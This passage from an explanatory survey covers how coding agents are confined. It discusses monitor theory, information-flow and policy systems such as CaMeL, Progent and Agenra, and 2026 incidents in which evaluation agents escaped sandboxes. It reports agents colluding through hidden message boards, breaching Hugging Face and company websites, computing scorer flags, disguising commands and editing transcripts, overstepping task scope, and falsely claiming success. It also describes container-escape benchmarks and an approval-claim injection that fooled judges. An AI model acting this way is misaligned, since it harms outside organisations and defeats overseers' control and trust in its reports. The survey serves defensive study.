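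This is largely Schneider's result adapted to irreversible actions, and the paper doesn't present the classical theory as its own. The theorems that don't assume perfect answers are more informative for choosing a guard. If a judge has fixed information about a call, each tolerated miss rate sets a minimum false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold or using a committee of judges with the same information can't lower that minimum, but giving the judge more information can.

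An operator can also set the judge's threshold using a sample of known violations. To keep the expected share of unsafe runs below a chosen figure δ, the operator aims for a miss rate of δ/*H* on each call in a run of *H* calls. This guarantee holds if the violations that occur in use resemble the sample. The paper tested this kind of calibration on 23 judges, using 132 short descriptions of tasks and attacks. Every judge had to block everything to meet a 5% miss target, mainly because the sample was too small. It contained only 35 violations, and each calibration could use only half of them, which is too few for the method to certify 5% for any judge. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the harmless descriptions.

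The bound no longer holds if an attacker can change what the judge reads. Adding a 16-token claim of administrator approval raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking also changes what an agent does next. The paper describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After one block, one system stops safely and the other proposes another violation. No test on recorded, unguarded runs can distinguish them. In live reruns, a small model acting as the gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, five attacks succeeded only when this gate was on, and 34 only when it was off.

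The last theorem concerns checking a policy before anyone uses it. If the policy language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no program can determine for every policy whether it ever forbids anything. A program can do so if counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed limit, which is enough to express spending caps and quotas.

### Why "no secret leaves" is not a property of one run

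Suppose two scripts both read the developer's key and then upload `status=ok`. The first would upload this whatever the key was. The second uploads `status=ok` if the first bit of the key is 1 and `status=failed` if it is 0, so only its upload reveals something about the key. A monitor can't tell the scripts apart from the record of a single run, because that record doesn't show what each would have sent if the key had been different.

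Schneider states the point formally. A monitor can enforce a policy 𝒫 on a set of runs Π only if the policy has the form

𝒫(Π): ∀σ ∈ Π: *P̂*(σ),

where *P̂* judges each run by itself. A policy on information flow compares runs with one another, so it doesn't have this form. Monitors that claim to prevent leaks therefore enforce some stricter rule that implies secrecy. The ban on network requests after reading the credentials file is one such rule, and it would stop the harmless script as well as the leaking one. Checking payloads for known strings isn't strict enough to imply secrecy, since it would pass both.

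### How CaMeL follows information

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
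3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people or services that may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

In the README example, the attacker's sentence would reach only the quarantined model, so it couldn't add a step to the plan. If the contents of the credentials file still ended up in the report, the policy could block the upload because the reporting service isn't among the permitted readers. Like Schneider's monitors, CaMeL protects secrets by enforcing a rule stricter than secrecy requires. Its labels record where a value came from, not how much it reveals, so CaMeL may also block a harmless summary of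 a private file.

Singh and Srinivasa report that in its original evaluation, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office work with injected attacks. An undefended agent solved 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's performance comparable, which is fair for such tasks. The gap could well be larger for coding agents, because it is hard to plan a repair before reading the code.

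CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the restricted language still includes features such as exceptions and reflection (code that inspects or changes itself), which prevent strong guarantees about information flow. The labels also cover only values that the interpreter handles. If the plan runs `python report.py`, the interpreter does not track which files the script opens, so the script still needs a sandbox.

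### Rules that people write by hand

CaMeL's policy functions need an author, and so does every other rule a monitor applies. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for the purpose. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This rule pauses any transfer to someone outside the family until the user approves it. A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the model reconsider. In the last case, a fixed rule flags the action, but a model decides how to respond.

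The condition `is_to_family_member` is an ordinary function that a programmer or a model has to write. Functions that check code mostly search its text, for example for a call that deletes files, so they share the weakness of command filters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analysing data flow would be more accurate.

The researchers tested hand-written rules on 25 categories of risky code and report that the rules caught over 90% of cases. In their detailed counts, the rules matched 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 matched programs harmless. In a simulated household, rules eliminated every hazardous action, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. These results show that the language can express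 useful rules. They are weaker evidence that such rules would catch unforeseen dangers, because the researchers wrote them from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, and prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios.

### Rules that a model writes and a solver checks

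A general rule has to suit every task, so it is too loose for some or too strict for others. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) instead have a model write a policy for each task. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on their arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that e-mail. The list requires reading recent e-mails and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent e-mails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and following it would require widening the policy again.

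Progent uses a solver to compare the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the solver checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A policy update that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, and someone must approve any other update. An injection can therefore mislead the model that writes the policy, but it can't silently gain new permissions. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo expanded permissions.

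| Handling of policy updates | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Every update accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The well-known drop from 39.9% to 1.0% comes from the setting that approves every expansion. The solver's verdict had no effect there, so the figure measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The 0% depends on the assumption that the reviewer rejects malicious addresses and unrestricted payments. People reviewing dangerous commands in Anthropic's study did much worse. Singh and Srinivasa report that completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%, and completion under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%.

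The solver shows that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it doesn't show that the old policy was right. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign, and they exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. The README attack can be one of these, since the task requires an upload to the reporting service. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that people make mistakes when they write Progent policies by hand, and that the model that updates the policies relies on its prompt for protection against manipulation. It recommends that a separate, isolated model evaluate the updates.

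### Rules about what a tool's code does

A policy on tool calls depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing a file but also logs its own name and the size of the text to a metrics module. A rule that relies on this description would also permit the undisclosed logging, even in a closed-source project, where it may leak private data.

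A prototype from Brown University analyses a tool's code and lists the kinds of effects it can have, such as writing files or contacting the network. The analysis covers every possible run, so by itself it would have to reject a tool that could write anywhere, even if a particular call stayed in the workspace. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives the limits for that call. The analysis checks that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or altered its limits. A policy engine on the user's side then decides whether to allow the call.

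The analysis derives the list of effects from the code, but Adam and colleagues assume that a correct policy already exists. A preliminary test on one real tool server found effects that no sandbox covered. Like AgentKernel's manifests, the approach suits tools with a fixed purpose better than it suits a shell.

### Rules with a verified core

Widening one permission in a correct policy can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, consider a task that may delete files A and B once each. The monitor searches its permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B. The agent could also now delete A twice.

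Progent doesn't have this problem because its permissions never run out, but that also means its rules alone can't limit an agent to one e-mail. Agenra can set such a limit, and it counts failed attempts too. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote its central checks in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs, and the code that runs is the code they proved correct. When someone revises a policy, Agenra looks for a proof that the new version still allows every sequence of calls the old one did. Of 51 revisions the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one.

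The proofs don't cover the whole system. Agenra still depends on the labels on data, the tools' declared effects, and the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core all being correct. It also uses Python objects to keep the agent away from the monitor's data, but arbitrary Python code in the same process can get around them.

### Mistakes by the policy's author

A proof about the monitor cannot catch a mistake in the policy, as an example from Shivakumar and colleagues shows. Their agent is allowed to e-mail Alice the public part of a private report, once. The monitor applied each version of their policy correctly, but the first two versions left gaps. The first required the message to be public and the address to come from the company directory, but it did not require the text to come from the report, so the agent could use its one e-mail to send some other public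 text. The second added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields, but an attacker's document could still pass through that tool. They needed a further rule to close this gap.

In his survey of 39 papers, Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism assumes an honest policy author, and that none of the papers addresses mistakes in writing policies. The assumption of honesty may not hold if a project's settings can define the policy, because a stranger may have written the project. It is harder to check whether an honest author has written the policy correctly. A solver can find contradictions in a policy, and a proof can show that a revision keeps old tasks working, but both methods only compare formal statements, so they can't check a policy against what the developer intended, which isn't formally stated.

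### Actions that nobody requested

A rule's author may also fail to foresee what a well-meaning agent will do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and recorded overeager actions, such as deleting unrelated files or an old backup of credentials. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Removing that statement from the same scenarios raised its rate of such actions to 17.1%, the figure that Rashidi cites. Across the models compared, the increase ranged from 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

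Qu and colleagues selected only scenarios that could provoke overstepping, so the 17.1% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026), which also builds its scenarios to provoke overstepping, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. The result with the statement included suggests that a purely advisory sentence can help a great deal, but Qu and colleagues caution that the agent may be matching the statement's wording rather than working out the limits of the task.

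Someone has to write those limits down for each task before a monitor can enforce them. Progent comes closest to this by having a model write a policy for each task, but that model has to infer the same unstated limits that the agent misjudged. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against injected attacks rather than overeager agents.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) lists factors a judge should consider when deciding whether an action was out of scope. A request to fix the build gives the agent more latitude than a request to fix one test, and an approval earlier in the session can widen or narrow the scope. A fixed rule can't weigh these factors. Another factor is whether the user can reverse the action, which a developer can often determine in advance. She could let the agent edit any file under version control but require her approval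 before it deletes a file that has no other copy.

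## How have confined agents reached outside systems, and how can a boundary be tested?

A rule about what an agent may do works only if the agent can't get round the boundary that enforces it. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems from test environments, and the developers had believed most of those environments were closed. The most serious cases happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where researchers ask a model to attack a practice target. To measure the model's full ability, the researchers switch off the classifiers that customers' agents run under. These agents therefore probably attacked their surroundings harder than a coding agent on a laptop would, but the boundaries around them were made of familiar parts such as containers, virtual machines and network filters.

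### Escaping a container on purpose

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well models break out of a container when told to. They point out that container security usually focuses on how an attacker first gets to run code. An agent can run code from the start, because that is what the container is for.

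The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a command line inside a container, usually with administrator rights in that container. The researchers tell it to escape, but not which weakness they have planted. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and a file on that machine holds a secret string called a flag. An agent that submits the flag has escaped the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine and can't damage the researchers' computers.

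| Layer | Tasks | Examples of planted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Orchestration** (software that manages many containers) | 4 | Excessive permissions, exposed secrets |
| **Container engine and runtime** | 8 | A container with too many privileges, access to Docker's control socket |
| **Host kernel** | 6 | Known flaws in old kernels, weak separation between namespaces |

Security experts rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to solve it. In the first results, from March 2026, each model attempted each task five times. The largest models escaped reliably at levels 1 and 2, which cover mistakes a professional could exploit in under half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5, though some solved the easier kernel tasks. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

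These results were out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues then tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent had crashed it with its own attack. The larger limit accounts for some of the improvement, since success rates rise with computation.

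Every task in the benchmark contained a known weakness, nobody monitored the agent, and attacks on the hypervisor were out of scope, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview can escape from a correctly configured and fully patched container. They do show that an operator can no longer count on an agent missing a mistake. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default, citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum. Even a hypervisor may not be enough, because a September 2026 report described an off-the-shelf virtual machine that failed to contain a cyber-capable model.

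During development, models found four routes to the flag that the researchers had not planned. Two used default login credentials that the researchers had left in the virtual machine, the layer that was supposed to have no known weakness. The researchers closed these routes only after reading the transcripts of successful runs to check how each agent had got out.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

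In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in separate containers without direct internet access. To install software, they used Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted and that could fetch packages from the internet for them. Some research workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache, but OpenAI identifies Artifactory as the agents' main way out.

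Agents could write to the server, although the design assumed it would only deliver packages. The server also did not keep its users apart. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own. They could do this without exploiting any flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

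Agents needed a flaw to reach the internet, and by 26 May they had found one that made the server send requests to outside addresses for them. The server had network access that the agents lacked and used it at their request, which made it a confused deputy.

OpenAI had several warnings. Around the same date, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the server unavailable, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the flawed functions. It resumed cybersecurity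 evaluations on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them joined a new message board on the rebuilt server. The agents on the board wrote their messages as folder names, and they could create folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

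About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions, but METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. METR's account deserves some weight because its investigators read the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but they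 relied on AI agents for much of the analysis and say those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report indicates.

Only some of the boundary's layers failed. On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained administrator control of the surrounding virtual machine. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out through Artifactory, a service that the network rules permitted.

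### Anthropic's evaluations and OpenAI's name lookups

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding that Claude might have reached the internet in some of them. It then disclosed three incidents involving three different models.

These agents didn't have to break out of their environment, because a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access", according to Anthropic, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a security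 company's system automatically installed the package to scan it for malware, which gave Claude access to credentials there. An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

The mistaken assumption that the environment was offline also weakened the models' own judgement as a safeguard, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated has less reason to avoid harming a real website. The research model did stop during part of its run, after identifying a cloud account as unrelated to the exercise. This is some evidence that judgement can help even under that assumption, but the model had already entered the account.

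In October, Anthropic reported further cases in which the models were allowed to use the internet. These runs relied on the models staying within their instructions and the limits of their web tools, which they failed to do. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in one of its scripts, and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although it had been told to stop before submitting it. In other runs, models used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, but it has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable.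 Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in a test, but this is weak evidence that they would stop cases not yet reported.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, a route that a filter was wrongly assumed to have closed. This happened less than a month after OpenAI had published its plan for stricter network isolation. Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI responded by pausing further training runs of its latest internal model.

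### Badly built sandboxes or a limit of isolation?

A TechRadar article, whose author runs a vendor and may have a commercial interest, attributes the incidents to badly built sandboxes. Much of the record supports this. OpenAI gave thousands of untrusted agents the same login to a complex server with internet access, and put them back to work two days after finding the server compromised. On 19 July, agents escaped from an Artifactory container by using a published flaw in the Linux kernel. Green says it had been public for weeks and OpenAI had not patched it. Anthropic's environment had no working network boundary.

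The remedies were also mostly ordinary engineering, and OpenAI could have applied any of them before July. It required its research workloads to run in microVMs, initially blocked all their outgoing connections, and removed Artifactory from the environment.

Blaming the sandbox's construction is hardest to justify for the flaws in Artifactory that JFrog itself didn't know about. OpenAI could not have patched them, and after it blocked the first ones, the agents found another. A critic could still argue that a good design would have assumed the server would be compromised and kept it off the internet. That is fair, but it requires treating every service the agents can reach as part of the sandbox boundary, which is a much higher standard than installing updates promptly.

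Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues that isolation alone can't contain agents that share any channel. The message boards are strong evidence for this. If OpenAI had put each agent in a flawless virtual machine but kept the package server, the agents could still have left notes for one another, because they used permissions they legitimately had. The notes also made the agents more dangerous. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

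However, a channel between agents doesn't necessarily let them reach outside systems. Without a route from Artifactory to the internet, the 1,200 agents could have exchanged messages but not attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's first three incidents don't support Green's argument either, because those agents had an open connection and didn't need one another's help. A working network block would probably have prevented all three.

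Green's argument applies more widely if a channel includes any output from the sandbox that another program or person later uses. A coding agent has to return its code, and two agents working on the same repository can exchange messages through its files. A developer can narrow such channels but can't remove them without making the agent useless. The TechRadar article's explanation therefore fits Anthropic's first incidents well, but explaining OpenAI's requires Green's argument too, because poor construction let the agents onto the internet and the shared server let hundreds of separately confined agents work as a group.

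If isolation isn't enough, something has to check what agents do with the access they keep. OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and harness cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to under 1% of the earlier rate. Codex's Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these tests itself and knew what it was looking for, so a monitor might do worse on an unfamiliar attack. METR found that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task, which is a reason not to let agents decide whether an action is allowed.

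### Is the boundary there at all?

A missing boundary is hard to notice because an unconfined agent completes ordinary tasks at least as well as a confined one. A successful run therefore doesn't show whether the boundary is there. For example, Claude Code by default runs commands unconfined when its sandbox can't start, and Kubernetes network rules can be in place without anything enforcing them. In Anthropic's evaluations, the agents were told that they were offline, and their tasks ran anyway.

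A useful test attempts something that the boundary should prevent. The developer with the README could run these attempts inside her sandbox before giving the agent any work:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Result if the boundary holds |
|---|---|
| Read a dummy credentials file in the home directory | The command fails, and the file's contents don't appear in its output |
| Add a line to a file outside the repository | The file is unchanged when she opens it from outside |
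| Connect to a test server that is not on the allowlist | The server's own record shows no connection |
| Look up a unique name in a domain she controls | The domain's name server receives no query |
| Leave a note on the company's package server | A second sandbox can't find the note |

She should also make each attempt once from an ordinary terminal, where it should succeed. Otherwise a mistyped address would look like a working network block. The attempts that test the sandbox have to start the same way as the agent's own commands, because a sandbox may cover shell commands but not the harness's file tools. If the harness repeats these attempts at every start and refuses to continue when one succeeds, a sandbox that fails to start will be detected.

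Such a test covers only the routes its author thought of. OpenAI's agents wrote their first notes in files and their later ones in folder names, so a test that only tried to leave a file on the rebuilt server might have passed while agents could still communicate.

### Measuring effects instead of reading logs

The right-hand column of the table relies on evidence from outside the sandbox, as did the observer in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment. A guard's log is weaker evidence because it contains only the guard's decisions. If the guard blocks one upload and `report.py` sends the same data by another route, the log records only the successful block.

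Agents may also tamper with records of their actions. METR found that the ExploitGym agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they obtained their flags. They developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the record. METR had not read OpenAI's report when it published its own.

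An agent's summary of its work is even less reliable. In SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 86.7% of its failed runs. The flag shows whether a run succeeded, because an agent that hasn't reached the file shouldn't be able to produce the string.

That reasoning fails if the agent can get the string another way. The ExploitGym agents worked out within hours how the evaluation generated its flags, and could then calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. A boundary test should therefore use a new random string for each run and store it only on the far side of the boundary. Even then, recovering the string shows that the boundary failed but not where, so Marchand and colleagues had to read transcripts to discover the default login credentials.

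Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how hard they are to find from transcripts alone. Its first search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while collecting material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, looking first for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. A record of outgoing connections, kept outside the test environment, would probably have shown much sooner which runs had reached outside systems.

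### When no agent escapes

An agent may fail to escape during a test because it stops trying, as some models did in SandboxEscapeBench. GPT-5.2 stopped before using its full token allowance in 92.3% of its failed runs, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never did. An operator who tested a container only with GPT-5.2 could have overestimated how secure it was.

The token allowance matters for the same reason, and Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at one limit doesn't rule out a weakness. On 6 July, for example, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory server and failed each time. They got through two days later, so anyone who had stopped testing on 6 July would have called the repair a success.

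Testers can partly compensate for this by helping the attacker. When Marchand and colleagues told the models the weakness in advance, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on the hard tasks, but GPT-5 improved little with a large allowance. A boundary that withstands an informed attacker is more likely to withstand later models, which may find the weakness unaided. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, because a seemingly harmless change elsewhere can reopen a route that was closed in an earlier test.

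### Monitoring an agent inside a virtual machine

Stronger isolation can make an escape harder to detect. Endpoint monitoring software records which programs run on employees' laptops and which files they open. It can record what `report.py` does on the laptop itself, but not what it does inside a virtual machine such as Cowork's.

A company can install a second monitor inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gains administrator rights there, as two did at OpenAI, may be able to switch it off. The company can also monitor the machine's connections to the outside, such as the network proxy and shared folders. A monitor there is safe from the agent but misses everything that stays inside the machine, including the hours of probing that may come before an escape. The two monitors' logs are most useful together, because an upload that appears in the proxy's log but not in the inner monitor's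 suggests that someone has tampered with the inner monitor.

Anthropic has added a classifier at the harness that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the agent from using the refusal to plan its next attempt, but the classifier can still miss an attack hidden in a script. OpenAI is installing more sensors on the machines that host its sandboxes, and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

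In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected the scan and the responders correctly identified its source, but they let the run continue, so more alerts would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.
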